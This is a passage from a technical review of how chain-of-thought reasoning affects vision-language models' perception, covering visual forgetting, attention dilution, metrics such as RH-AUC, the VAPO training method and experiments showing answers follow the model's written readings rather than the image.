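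The two prompts also asked for different answer formats. One requested a single word or phrase, while the other asked the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. Some questions were open-ended, and a short phrase is easier to match with a reference answer, so the difference in format may have favoured direct answering, especially for a specialised model that had learned to give short medical answers. The comparison also tests the effect of a prompt rather than a thinking mode, so it doesn't show how Gemini or Grok would perform with more built-in reasoning.

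Wu and colleagues argue that the models' perception is at fault. As they blurred the images, accuracy fell sharply for reasoned answers and more slowly for direct ones. Removing the images or blacking them out also reduced accuracy more for reasoned answers. They suggest that direct answering only looks robust because the model can guess likely answers without seeing the image.

Reasoned answers depended more on a clear image than direct answers did, which complicates the idea that reasoning makes models rely less on images. One way to reconcile this with No-Image++ is that a reasoning model produces a description even when the image is useless, then draws a wrong conclusion from that description. A model answering directly may pick the most common answer, which is sometimes right.

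Wu and colleagues then tried to help the models see by adding two things to the prompt: the coordinates of a box around the relevant part of the image, and a written description produced by an expert-level model. They tested this on SLAKE, the only one of the five benchmarks that provides the boxes. The table shows accuracy without the additions and with both.

| Model | Direct, no help | Reasoning, no help | Direct, both additions | Reasoning, both additions |
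|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |

With both additions, accuracy with reasoning rose by 10.0 to 18.3 points. This closed the gap with direct answering for three of the models, where reasoning led by 0.1 to 0.2 points, effectively a tie. Hulu-Med-7B still did much better when it answered directly.

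The additions also helped direct answering, by as much as 12.4 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. The written description was the more useful addition for that model, and on its own raised accuracy with reasoning from 66.2% to 81.2%. But a good description may nearly state the answer, so that the model no longer has to interpret the image. The result is similar to Wang and colleagues' finding that a model answers chart questions better when it receives the values as text. It supports the view that models can reason about medical findings described in words, but doesn't show that they can learn to recognise those findings in images.

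Reasoning relies on text, so a good description helps it, but wrong boxes and descriptions severely reduced its accuracy.

### When there is no image to read

Thinking has a different effect when a model reads exact symbols instead of an image. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) reports that thinking lowered "perceptual" errors and raised causal ones. This does not contradict the losses in visual tasks, because the models received only text, such as lists of objects, grids drawn with characters, chessboards and computer logs. The perceptual questions asked about things that the text stated or displayed.

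In the grid world, thinking raised error rates on causal questions, such as which squares would still be passable after a flood had spread, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. On perceptual questions, it lowered error rates from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. The proposed explanation is that careful rereading can settle a perceptual question, while simulating future events gives a model more chances to invent plausible steps.

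Thinking didn't increase causal errors in the other settings. In chess, it lowered GPT-5.4-mini's causal error rate from 52.0% to 13.0% and slightly lowered the rates of both Claude models. On questions about computer logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved in every category as it thought more, and its overall accuracy rose from 79.2% to 86.2%. HalluWorld is therefore poor evidence that thinking generally helps perception and harms causal reasoning.

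The contrast between text and images is clearer in counting. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) asked models to count target items scattered through a text. In six comparisons with five targets in about 1,000 tokens, accuracy ranged from 20% to 100% without thinking and from 96.7% to 100% with it. Counting step by step evidently works well when each item is already a distinct piece of text, but in an image the model must first decide where one object ends and another begins.

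### Newer models and mixed results

Most of the losses described above occurred in models such as Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which now have successors. Newer models don't always show the same losses, even on the same benchmarks.

In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), prompted reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial relations, from 70.8% to 67.0%. This is consistent with Kancheti and colleagues' results. The same prompt lowered the model's score on ChartQA by 4.2 points. But when Wu and colleagues tested the newer Qwen3-VL-Instruct, reasoning raised its accuracy on CV-Bench and four other general benchmarks. The prompts differed as well as the models, so the difference in results may not come entirely from better training.

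*OVO-S-Bench* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking variants of nine models, including several sizes of Qwen3.5, on spatial questions about video. On questions about the current view, thinking lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on average, with losses in six of the nine pairs. On questions that required combining several frames, it raised accuracy by 3.9 points on average, with gains in eight pairs. Jin and colleagues also found that reasoning helps models combine information from several images.

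The effect also depended on model size, with thinking lowering the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's overall score by 1.3 points but raising the 9-billion-parameter version's by 6.7. When Qwen3.5 failed in thinking mode, it often used up its 32,000-token budget without answering, whereas most other models' failures more often involved mistakes about what the video showed.

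## Do models neglect the image as their reasoning grows longer?

Models attend less to an image as they write more, but it is much less clear that this causes their mistakes. Visual forgetting is the hypothesis that a model uses the image less as its reasoning grows longer, so its answer depends increasingly on its own text and language priors. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* used the term as early as March 2025. If the hypothesis is right, a model might read a bar's height correctly at first and later replace that reading with a height based on its language priors.

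The main evidence is that accuracy on visual questions sometimes peaks and then falls as models trained to reason write more. But a difficult image can cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer.

### Why attention to the image falls

Each time a model writes a token, its layers take weighted averages of vectors from the tokens so far. These weights are the model's attention. The model gives each earlier token a score, s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

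αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Each new word the model writes adds a term to the sum that normalises its attention weights, while the number of visual tokens stays the same. *Look on Demand* (2026) therefore describes long chains-of-thought as diluting attention to the image.

Longer reasoning can reduce the image's share of attention even if the model scores the visual tokens exactly as before. Suppose a prompt has 100 text tokens and the visual tokens receive 20% of the attention. If the model then writes 300 more tokens that score as highly on average as the first 100, the visual share falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 4 × 0.8), or about 6%. A model can offset this by scoring the visual tokens higher when they are relevant, but some decline seems hard to avoid. *Remember-R1* (2026) reports a decline on two benchmarks even for a model trained specifically to keep using the image.

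### Reasoning models and the models they came from

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning-trained models with their Qwen2.5-VL base models on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination: MMVP, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHAL. Every reasoning model did worse overall than its base model, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Models trained only by reinforcement learning lost less accuracy than those that first imitated worked examples.

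Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to reasoning itself, but further training also changed the models in other ways, and one of their own tests suggests that the training is responsible. When they made the models skip their reasoning by leaving the reasoning block empty, accuracy fell on perception questions as well as reasoning ones. If the written reasoning had been making the models neglect the image, removing it should have helped. The test isn't conclusive, because the models had learned always to fill the block, so an empty one was unfamiliar.

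They also measured attention and found that a reasoning model gave less of it to visual tokens than a non-reasoning model did, especially in its deeper layers, and more to the user's instruction. Longer reasoning shifted attention further from the visual tokens and towards the instruction. In one example, the model correctly found a grey wall in a picture after reasoning of normal length, but with longer reasoning its attention moved towards the end of the question.

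Dilution can't fully explain this shift. The instruction, like the image, has a fixed number of tokens, so extra text should reduce its share of attention too. Something else must have raised the instruction's attention scores relative to the image's, perhaps the training or the method used to lengthen the reasoning.

### Making the reasoning longer or shorter

Liu and colleagues controlled the length of reasoning in three ways. The simplest was a hard limit on tokens. Another was to interrupt the model and add the word "Wait", which prompted it to continue. In the method behind their main published curves, they changed the model's internal vectors directly. They averaged these vectors over long traces and over short ones, took the difference, d, and added a multiple of it to the model's vectors, S, at every layer:

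S_steered = S + αd

Here α ranged from −0.15 to 0.15, and higher values produced longer reasoning.

Across five models and six benchmarks, accuracy typically rose as reasoning grew longer, then fell. Mathematics questions benefited from longer reasoning than perception questions did. On MMHAL, a hallucination benchmark, models did best with short or moderate reasoning. Some reasoning helped even on perception questions, so the results don't fit the simplest version of visual forgetting, in which every additional sentence makes perception worse.

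The later decline could result from visual forgetting or be a side effect of steering. Liu and colleagues collected the long and short traces from the benchmark questions. If harder questions drew longer traces, the difference between the two averages would reflect difficulty or uncertainty as well as length. Adding that difference might make a model doubt an easy answer, which would lower accuracy even if the model used the image as much as before. The word "Wait" could have a similar effect. A hard limit can also cut off a chain before it reaches an answer.

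### What RH-AUC measures

The best length differs between tasks, so Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy at a single length can mislead. They propose RH-AUC, the area under a curve relating reasoning to hallucination. It uses RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning and 500 perception questions drawn from existing benchmarks.

To compute it, they run a model at several reasoning lengths. Each length gives one point, with reasoning accuracy (R) on the horizontal axis and perception accuracy (H) on the vertical axis, so a higher H means fewer hallucinations. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the points by R and add up the area under the lines that join them:

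RH-AUC = Σᵢ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2

Suppose a model scores 40% on reasoning and 60% on perception with short reasoning, 48% and 64% with medium reasoning, and 50% and 56% with long reasoning. Rescaling each measure from 0 to 1 within that model gives the points (0, 0.5), (0.8, 1) and (1, 0). The area under the lines joining these points is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A high value means that perception stays near the model's best level over most of its range of reasoning accuracy.

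The table gives results for all nine models that Liu and colleagues evaluated on RH-Bench. RL stands for reinforcement learning and SFT for supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Tokens per perception answer | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-R1-3B | RL | 48.7% | 122 | 43.8% | 0.46 |
| Curr-ReFT-3B | SFT, then RL | 50.6% | 134 | 42.5% | 0.47 |
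| Ocean-R1-3B | RL | 52.8% | 131 | 45.6% | 0.53 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | SFT, then RL | 55.7% | 163 | 44.2% | 0.46 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | RL | 63.3% | 110 | 50.4% | 0.52 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | SFT, then RL | 59.2% | 188 | 48.9% | 0.54 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | RL | 62.0% | 140 | 54.0% | 0.55 |
| MM-R1-7B | RL | 60.3% | 140 | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | RL | 62.3% | 90 | 51.8% | 0.63 |

Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the two that wrote the most on perception questions were the least accurate on them. Both had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of training.

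RH-AUC is also a poor guide to which model is better. MM-Eureka matched MM-R1 on reasoning and beat it on perception, yet its RH-AUC was lower. This can happen because rescaling each model's scores separately removes their overall level. RH-AUC treats a model whose perception score varies between 60% and 64% like one whose score varies between 20% and 90%.

If the rescaling works this way, as the description suggests, a more serious problem is that RH-AUC would give the same value to a model whose perception worsens as its reasoning improves and to one that improves at both. The area is 0.5 whether perception falls or rises in a straight line as reasoning accuracy increases. Most of the published values are close to 0.5.

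### Stopping the reasoning early

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), Tian, Zou and colleagues measured how accuracy changes within a single chain of reasoning. They interrupted three reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and told them to answer at once. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, it ended more than 2 points below its peak, which cancelled out most of the gain from reasoning.

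They also used a language model to classify the errors that one of the models, Vision-R1, made after full reasoning. Tian's conference slides attribute 57.2% of these to perception, 21.1% to logic, 12.3% to a conflict between the reasoning and the answer, and 9.4% to missing knowledge. The published paper, which uses a different grader and has no separate category for conflicts, gives 55.2% for perception and 33.1% for logic. The perception share changes little between the two, but the logic share depends on how the categories are defined.

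According to the slides, stopping the reasoning earlier could have prevented 41.9% of the errors, including more than half of the perception errors. Tian and colleagues conclude that these models could answer correctly at first, but further reasoning led them to wrong answers.

However, an error counts as recoverable if the model gives the right answer at any of several stopping points, so guessing can produce a high figure when there are enough of them. A model that guessed independently at ten points on a four-option question would be right at least once 94% of the time. Tian and colleagues recovered between 4.5% and 8.8% of errors with single stopping points, and 15.4% with four points together. These figures also leave out the correct answers that stopping early would have made wrong.

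One example is a chart question about the total profit of the top three American industries. The correct answer was 20.5 million. After full reasoning, the model added 7.4, 7.2 and 8.1 and answered 22.7. When stopped after the first industry, it answered 20.5, though it had written down only one of the three values by then. It may have read the other two from the image or been lucky.

Without reasoning, the model answered 24.8, which was further from the truth than its answer after full reasoning. It also did worse without reasoning when counting white cats in a photograph of four, answering 6 directly, 4 when stopped early and 5 after full reasoning. In both cases the model was wrong after full reasoning, but it hadn't abandoned a correct direct answer.

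### Showing the image again

Tian and colleagues then measured attention in one randomly chosen geometry example and found that the share going to the image fell almost to zero. To test whether this mattered, they inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning, a method they call visual replay. In a second test, they instead inserted a sentence such as "I need to see the image", called a focus prompt. Both methods made attention to the image jump immediately.

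Accuracy improved too, but only slightly. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with the first column calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Focus prompt | Visual replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 49.1% | 49.7% | 50.6% |
| Vision-R1-7B | 50.4% | 51.0% | 51.7% |

This is evidence for visual forgetting, because a model already making full use of the image should gain nothing from seeing it again. But the gains of 1.3 and 1.5 points are small for what Tian and colleagues call the fundamental cause. They also didn't compare visual replay with inserting an irrelevant image, so some of the gain may come from the interruption itself.

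In *ReMAP*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison by inserting visual content at different points in a model's reasoning and measuring the probability the model then gave to the correct answer. The same content helped more when inserted later, as visual forgetting predicts. But on V\*Bench, which tests the perception of small details, the relevant part of the image helped no more than a random wrong part. On a test of three-dimensional scenes, the correct scene helped more than a different scene, but its advantage over a scrambled version of itself was too small to distinguish from chance. Inserting an image can therefore help for reasons other than restoring forgotten details.

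### Rewarding a model for still seeing the image

Tian and colleagues also developed a training method, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), to keep reasoning based on the image. It extends Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from the better answers.

For each training image, GPT-5 writes 20 short claims, half of them true and half false, such as "Many bus windows are shattered." It doesn't see the question, so the model being trained can't easily judge the claims from its own reasoning. VAPO then cuts each reasoning trace at 20 random points and asks the model whether a claim is correct. The score sₖ is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one. If aₖ is the position of the check in a trace of T tokens, the perception reward is

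R_perc = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ, where wₖ = exp(1.5 × aₖ / T)

A check at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The total reward for a response is

R = R_acc + R_fmt + 0.1 × R_perc

where R_acc rewards a correct answer and R_fmt the required format. The perception term applies only if the answer is correct. Otherwise, a model could earn the reward by writing very little and judging the claims well.

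GRPO compares each reward with those of the other responses to the same question, of which there are five here:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage, Aᵢ, is positive and less likely if it is negative. If r is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the method maximises the average over all tokens of

min(r × Aᵢ, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × Aᵢ) − 0.01 × D

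The clip function holds r between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive for larger changes in the direction the advantage favours. The last term discourages the model from drifting from its starting point, and D measures the distance.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary GRPO gave an average score of 51.5% on ten benchmarks, and training it with VAPO gave 55.9%. Vision-R1, the strongest existing open model in the main comparison, scored 53.4%. Another of the team's tests gives the most direct evidence for visual forgetting. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged claims about the image less accurately as its reasoning progressed, until its accuracy was close to chance, whereas after training it stayed at about 90% throughout. The decline before training could partly reflect confusion caused by an unrelated question in the middle of a solution, but the test measures the accuracy of the model's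 answers about the image, which attention measurements do not.

Smaller training runs, each with 5,000 examples, help to show why VAPO works. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.0% |
| VAPO with claims that don't depend on visual details | 49.8% |
| VAPO with checks only in the first 60% of the reasoning | 51.8% |
| VAPO with checks only in the last 60% | 52.4% |
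| VAPO with checks throughout | 52.5% |

The claims have to be about visual details, so the gain doesn't come simply from adding a reward. But checks in the first 60% of the reasoning produced most of the benefit. If the main problem were models forgetting the image late in their reasoning, later checks should have had a much clearer advantage. VAPO may be improving perception in general.

The benchmark scores support this interpretation. Tian and colleagues describe VAPO as especially effective on vision-heavy tasks, based on a comparison with Vision-R1. VAPO outscored their own GRPO model, trained on the same data, by an average of 5.0 points on the six mathematical benchmarks and 3.5 on the four general ones. Yet they had found that long reasoning did the most harm on two of those general benchmarks, MMStar and HallusionBench.

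### Attention is not the same as use

Tian and colleagues also tried rewarding attention to the image directly, but more attention evidently doesn't guarantee better use of the image. Training with this reward gave an average of 51.8% on six benchmarks, barely above GRPO's 51.6%, while the perception reward reached 56.0%.

A token's effect on the output depends on both its attention weight and what the model does with its vector. *CausalPrune* (2026) proves that two networks can have identical attention weights but respond differently when a visual token is removed. In the proof, both networks spread their attention evenly over all tokens but process the removed token's contents differently. A token that receives little attention can therefore affect the output more than one that receives a lot.

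Attention patterns are also weak predictors of whether a model is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used them to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and scored at best 0.725, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using a single internal vector instead scored 0.956. The models did still need their attention to the image.

A better way to test whether a model uses the image is to disrupt the image, or the model's access to it, and see what changes. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) blocks attention to the visual tokens and measures the effect on accuracy. Jiang and colleagues kept a model's reasoning text fixed, scrambled the image and checked whether the most likely next token changed. It changed at 11.7% of positions in the first eighth of the reasoning but at 2.3% in the last eighth.

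The image influences later words less, but this isn't necessarily a fault. Once a model has written that sales were 40 and then 50, it can work out the increase without the chart. Sound reasoning would therefore show the same decline, both in the image's influence and in visual reflection. Scrambling the image also didn't consistently make the model's own text less likely. To show harmful forgetting, an experiment would have to test points where the next word should depend on the image, such as a new reading of a bar.

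In control experiments, *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* found little visual forgetting in reasoning chains of at most 512 tokens, though much longer chains may behave differently. The results from Tian and colleagues don't settle the question for long chains, because the models they studied averaged only about 200 to 340 tokens, while current thinking modes often write thousands.

### Long traces and difficult images

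If difficult images lead models both to write more and to make more mistakes, long traces will be less accurate even if their length does no harm. *Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this happens. Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as a model does more computation, here by writing longer reasoning.

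They started with 4,050 images of objects such as dogs, fish and musical instruments, with no background objects. An image generator then added one to four distracting objects to each, and four reasoning models had to classify the main object. Some distractors suggested the right answer, some suggested a wrong one and others were irrelevant. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly classified a ray as a fish, but answered "vehicle" after the generator added a tyre.

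Longer traces were less accurate for all four models. Adding distractors also lowered accuracy, but it changed the average length of the reasoning by less than 10%, and two of the models wrote slightly less. Distractors in text, by contrast, tend to make language models write more.

The content of the reasoning changed more than its length. As distractors took up more of the image, more of the details that models mentioned were about distractors. Qwen3-VL was right more than 97% of the time when less than 20% of these details concerned distractors, and almost always wrong when more than half did. Bae and colleagues suggest that the model's answer follows whatever it has mentioned most. The answer may also influence what the model mentions, since a model that has already decided the tyre is the main object will write more about it.

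Two further experiments weaken the case that longer reasoning makes models less accurate. When Bae and colleagues reduced the images' resolution, Qwen3-VL wrote more and became less accurate. The poorer image came first, so the long reasoning can't have been the original cause of the difficulty. When they gave models a thinking budget in the prompt, the models reasoned for much longer than usual, but their accuracy barely changed. Bae and colleagues say their results don't show that longer reasoning causes errors.

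Thinking did lower accuracy on Waterbirds, where models classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds and the background can be misleading. When the background matched the bird, thinking changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The table shows the results when it didn't match, such as for a waterbird over a field. The last column shows the results when the models were also told to think about the bird's own features.

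| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Thinking about the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.1% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Intern-S1-mini | 60.9% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 85.1% | 80.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and R1-OneVision-7B | 81.4% | 63.0% | 66.3% |

The comparisons for Intern-S1-mini and GLM-4.1V-9B use the same weights with and without thinking, so differences in training can't explain their losses. But the models were still using the image. In one trace, Qwen3-VL described a bird as a possible plover and shorebirds as waterbirds, then classified the bird as a landbird because it was flying over a field. With the added instruction, its reasoning covered the long wings and pointed beak, and it answered correctly. The field was also part of the image, so paying more attention to the whole image wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

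## How does a written misreading decide the final answer?

A model may take its answer from something it wrote earlier, even if it keeps attending to the image. Researchers have tested this most carefully on questions about which object is in front or on the left, where most open models' answers depend far more on what they have written than on the image.

ChartAnchor's explanation for its "Thinking Paradox" combines three effects: propagation, rationalisation and amplification of errors. Suppose a model looking at the earlier sales chart writes that the 2023 bar reaches 55, when it reaches 50. If the model then calculates a rise of 37.5%, the error has propagated to the answer. If it also invents support for 55, such as a gridline that the bar supposedly touches, it is rationalising the error. Amplification means that reasoning produces more errors, or larger ones, than direct answering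 would. An error can propagate without amplification, because the model might also have answered 37.5% directly.

The general idea, which two papers from 2024 call hallucination snowballing, is older than most thinking modes. According to *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, by Chenhao Zhang of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, one paper found that language models justify answers they have already given, and the other found that vision-language models accept earlier hallucinations. Neither located the point at which a model's own reasoning about an image first goes wrong. Finding that point is the main aim of Zhang's paper.

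### Ruling out length and format

Zhang tested 15 open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and six closed ones. Every question had two possible answers. For the open models, the software added "Answer: (" and compared the probabilities of the two option letters. It did this right after the question to get a direct answer, and after the model had written up to 512 tokens of reasoning to get a reasoned one. Differences in how a model phrases its answer weakened several of the comparisons described earlier, but they can't explain these results.

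On the main set of 2,850 questions, reasoning significantly lowered accuracy in six of eight models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised it by 2.5 points in one. Much of the loss came from 500 computer-drawn scenes in which the front shape was always the larger. Without those scenes, only three models did significantly worse with reasoning.

To test whether extra text alone could cause the loss, Zhang replaced the reasoning with equally long filler on subjects such as the history of paper-making. When the filler came directly before the answer, accuracy fell by up to 9.3 points because the filler changed which option letters the models preferred. When Zhang ended the model's turn after the filler and asked for the answer in a new turn, all eight models stayed within 2.3 points of their accuracy when answering directly, so length alone did little harm.

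Another control tested for visual forgetting by showing the image again after the reasoning. This recovered at most 0.8 points in any of the six models, and repeating the question as well recovered at most 1.5. The harm must therefore have come mainly from what the models wrote, at least in these short chains, which averaged about 50 to 310 tokens depending on the model.

### Where the false statement comes from

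When two shapes overlap, a viewer can tell which is in front because it hides part of the other. Height is a less reliable clue, since objects lower in a photograph are often closer to the camera. Zhang drew scenes for 1,600 questions in which neither height nor size predicted the answer. When answering directly, four of the seven main models named the lower shape as the closer one at least 84.9% of the time.

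Writing weakened this habit in all 13 open models tested on these scenes. That helped some of the models that relied on it, such as InternVL3-8B, which gained 4.8 points. But writing could also weaken a model's use of the overlap. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 96.3% of the time when it answered directly and lost 6.0 points when it reasoned. The experiments don't explain why writing changes how models use these visual clues.

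Across three sets of overlapping shapes, the seven main models gave 3,014 answers that were right when direct and wrong after reasoning. Two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, classified each by the last relation it stated before its conclusion:

| Last relation before the conclusion | Share of the 3,014 losses |
|---|---|
| False, such as naming the wrong shape as the front one | 57% |
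| True, but followed by the wrong answer | 24% |
| None stated | 20% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. On the same questions, reasoning also corrected 2,502 wrong answers. The seven models answered 19,817 questions, and reasoning changed whether they were right on about 28% of them but lowered overall accuracy by only 2.6 points, which is a small amplification. The effect varied greatly between sets, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 25.8 points on the scenes where the front shape was larger.

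The losses that followed a true statement came more from mistakes in language than in vision. A model might write "F is in front of K" and then answer no to "Is K behind F?" After a true statement, models answered such reversed questions wrongly 29.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% when the question gave the relation in the same direction as the statement. Nearly half of these losses came from one model, Molmo-7B-D.

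Zhang also had the models answer after every sentence of their reasoning, to find the sentence after which the answer changed permanently from right to wrong. On one set of scenes, the judges found that this sentence contradicted the image in 88.0% of cases, against 9.4% for comparable sentences in reasoning that ended correctly. Two to three sentences earlier, the right answer still had an average probability of 0.73. These cases therefore look more like propagation, in which a false statement leads to a wrong answer, than rationalisation, in which it is written to justify a wrong answer already reached.

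The wording of the question may have contributed. About 70% of the false relations agreed with what the question asked about, so a model asked whether the hexagon was in front tended to write that it was. In three models, however, a probe could recover the true order with 88% to 93% accuracy from the internal vectors at the word where the model stated the relation. Pushing the vectors in the direction the probe had found didn't raise the models' accuracy, so the correct information was present but not easy to use.

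### Changing the image but not the text

To see whether an answer depends on the image or the reasoning, Zhang made a twin of each image with the opposite correct answer. A model first reasoned about the original. The software then removed the concluding sentence, kept the rest of the reasoning, and asked for an answer once with the original image and once with its twin. If a is the right answer for the original, the effect of the image is

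E = P(a | original image) − P(a | twin image)

E is 100 points if the answer always follows the image and 0 if the image makes no difference. The table gives averages for the seven main models, with those in the first row calculated from the published scores.

| Images | E when answering directly | E with the model's own reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn overlapping shapes | 31.0 | 4.9 |
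| Mirrored photographs, with left/right questions | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Photographs with two objects pasted in, one over the other | 20.5 | 3.0 |

In text lock-in, the answer follows what the model has written even when the image contradicts it. Ignoring the mirrored twin isn't necessarily a fault, because a coherent answer should agree with the reasoning before it, and that reasoning was about the original photograph. Stronger evidence comes from the 125 cases in the mirrored-photograph test where the seven models' reasoning was already false for the original. Even with the original image and no interference from the experimenter, the models corrected none of these errors.

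The numbers depend partly on how much of the conclusion the software removes. Some models state their conclusion in several sentences, so removing only the last one leaves part of it behind. On the drawn scenes, a stricter removal rule raised the image's effect for Qwen3-VL-32B from 0.1 to 24.2 points, still far below the 92.8 points when the model answered directly.

The reverse experiment kept the image and changed the text. Zhang replaced the first statement about which shape was in front with a true one, then let the model continue. Five of six models were 14.3 to 34.9 points more accurate than when they answered directly. The exception, Molmo-7B-D, was 12.3 points less accurate because it often failed to reverse the true statement. Qwen3-VL-32B was 99.2% accurate after a true first statement, 17.6% after a false one, and 96.4% when it answered directly.

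These edits are the clearest evidence that a written reading causes the answer. They can't be used as a fix, because whoever makes them must already know the correct reading. Deleting the first statement didn't restore accuracy either, because the models made new mistakes as they continued.

### How accurate does the written reading have to be?

If answers follow written readings, simple arithmetic shows when reasoning will help. Let W be the share of written readings that are right. Let t be the chance of a right answer after a true reading, and f the chance after a false one. Then

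accuracy with reasoning = W × t + (1 − W) × f

Take an invented model that is right 85% of the time when it answers directly. When it reasons, 80% of its written readings are right, t is 95% and f is 5%. Its accuracy with reasoning is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

Reasoning therefore lowers this model's accuracy by 8 points. Five of those points are lost because its written readings are less accurate than its direct answers. The other three are lost in the final step, where the model gives wrong answers after correct readings (a loss of 4 points) more often than it gives right answers after incorrect readings (a gain of 1 point). If 92% of the written readings were correct, the model's accuracy would be about 88%, and reasoning would help. For reasoning to break even, about 89% of the written readings must be correct. This is higher than the model's direct accuracy because the final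 step adds errors of its own.

Real models show a similar pattern. The table gives results for five of them on 600 CV-Bench questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer.

| Model | Direct answers | Written readings | Answers after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.8% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.2% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
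| InternVL3-8B | 85.5% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 68.0% | 78.5% | 71.0% |

Molmo-7B-D fits least well, because on 45% of these questions its written reasoning didn't include which object was closer. Zhang predicted that reasoning would change accuracy by the difference in accuracy between written readings and direct answers. Across 13 combinations of model and benchmark, the prediction was off by 1.3 points on average.

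This success is less impressive than it looks, because answers that almost always follow the text must be about as accurate as the text. The arithmetic also can't predict whether a particular model will write accurate readings. It is useful for explaining why the same kind of reasoning can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

Training can evidently make a model's written readings more accurate than its direct answers. On the balanced scenes, thinking raised the accuracy of MiMo-VL-7B-RL by 5.7 points and that of GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking by 8.2. Both models' final answers still closely followed the relations they wrote down, but those relations were more accurate than their direct answers. Reasoning can therefore help despite text lock-in, as long as the model writes down the correct relation.

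### Swapping diagrams and charts

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on harder questions about mathematics, diagrams and academic subjects. They made 800 pairs of images that look alike but have different correct answers. A model first solved the problem for one image. The software then added a remark such as "Wait, let me check the image again", swapped in the other image, and let the model continue.

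All 15 models tested became less accurate. In another version of the test, the user asked four of them, in a new turn, to re-examine the image.

| Model | Second image on its own | Image swapped during the response | Image swapped, and user asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, non-thinking | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, non-thinking | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
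| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The models could read the second image, since they did well when they saw it alone. The thinking versions also routinely stopped to reconsider, writing remarks such as "wait" in at least 93% of their normal responses. The non-thinking versions usually did so when a system prompt encouraged it. When Shi and colleagues swapped the image at a point where a model had written such a remark itself, accuracy was about the same as before or lower.

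In the six pairs released by the same developer, the thinking version lost between 1.6 and 2.7 times as many accuracy points as the non-thinking one. Shi and colleagues describe thinking versions as nearly three times as vulnerable, which matches only the top of that range. Accuracy also fell steadily as the team kept more of the original reasoning. That result doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a longer extract also contains more of the solution and eventually the answer.

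A user's request restored most of the accuracy with the full reasoning still in place. Two differences between the tests may explain why Zhang found that showing the image again barely helped. Zhang's models saw the same image and had to give a letter at once, whereas these models saw a different image and could write a new response. A new response lets a model replace its old reading. A model that has misread an image once may well misread the same image again.

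Attention to the image played a causal part here. Doubling the weight on visual tokens after the swap raised the accuracy of the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B from 36.6% to 54.8%, still well below the 76.0% it reached on the second image alone.

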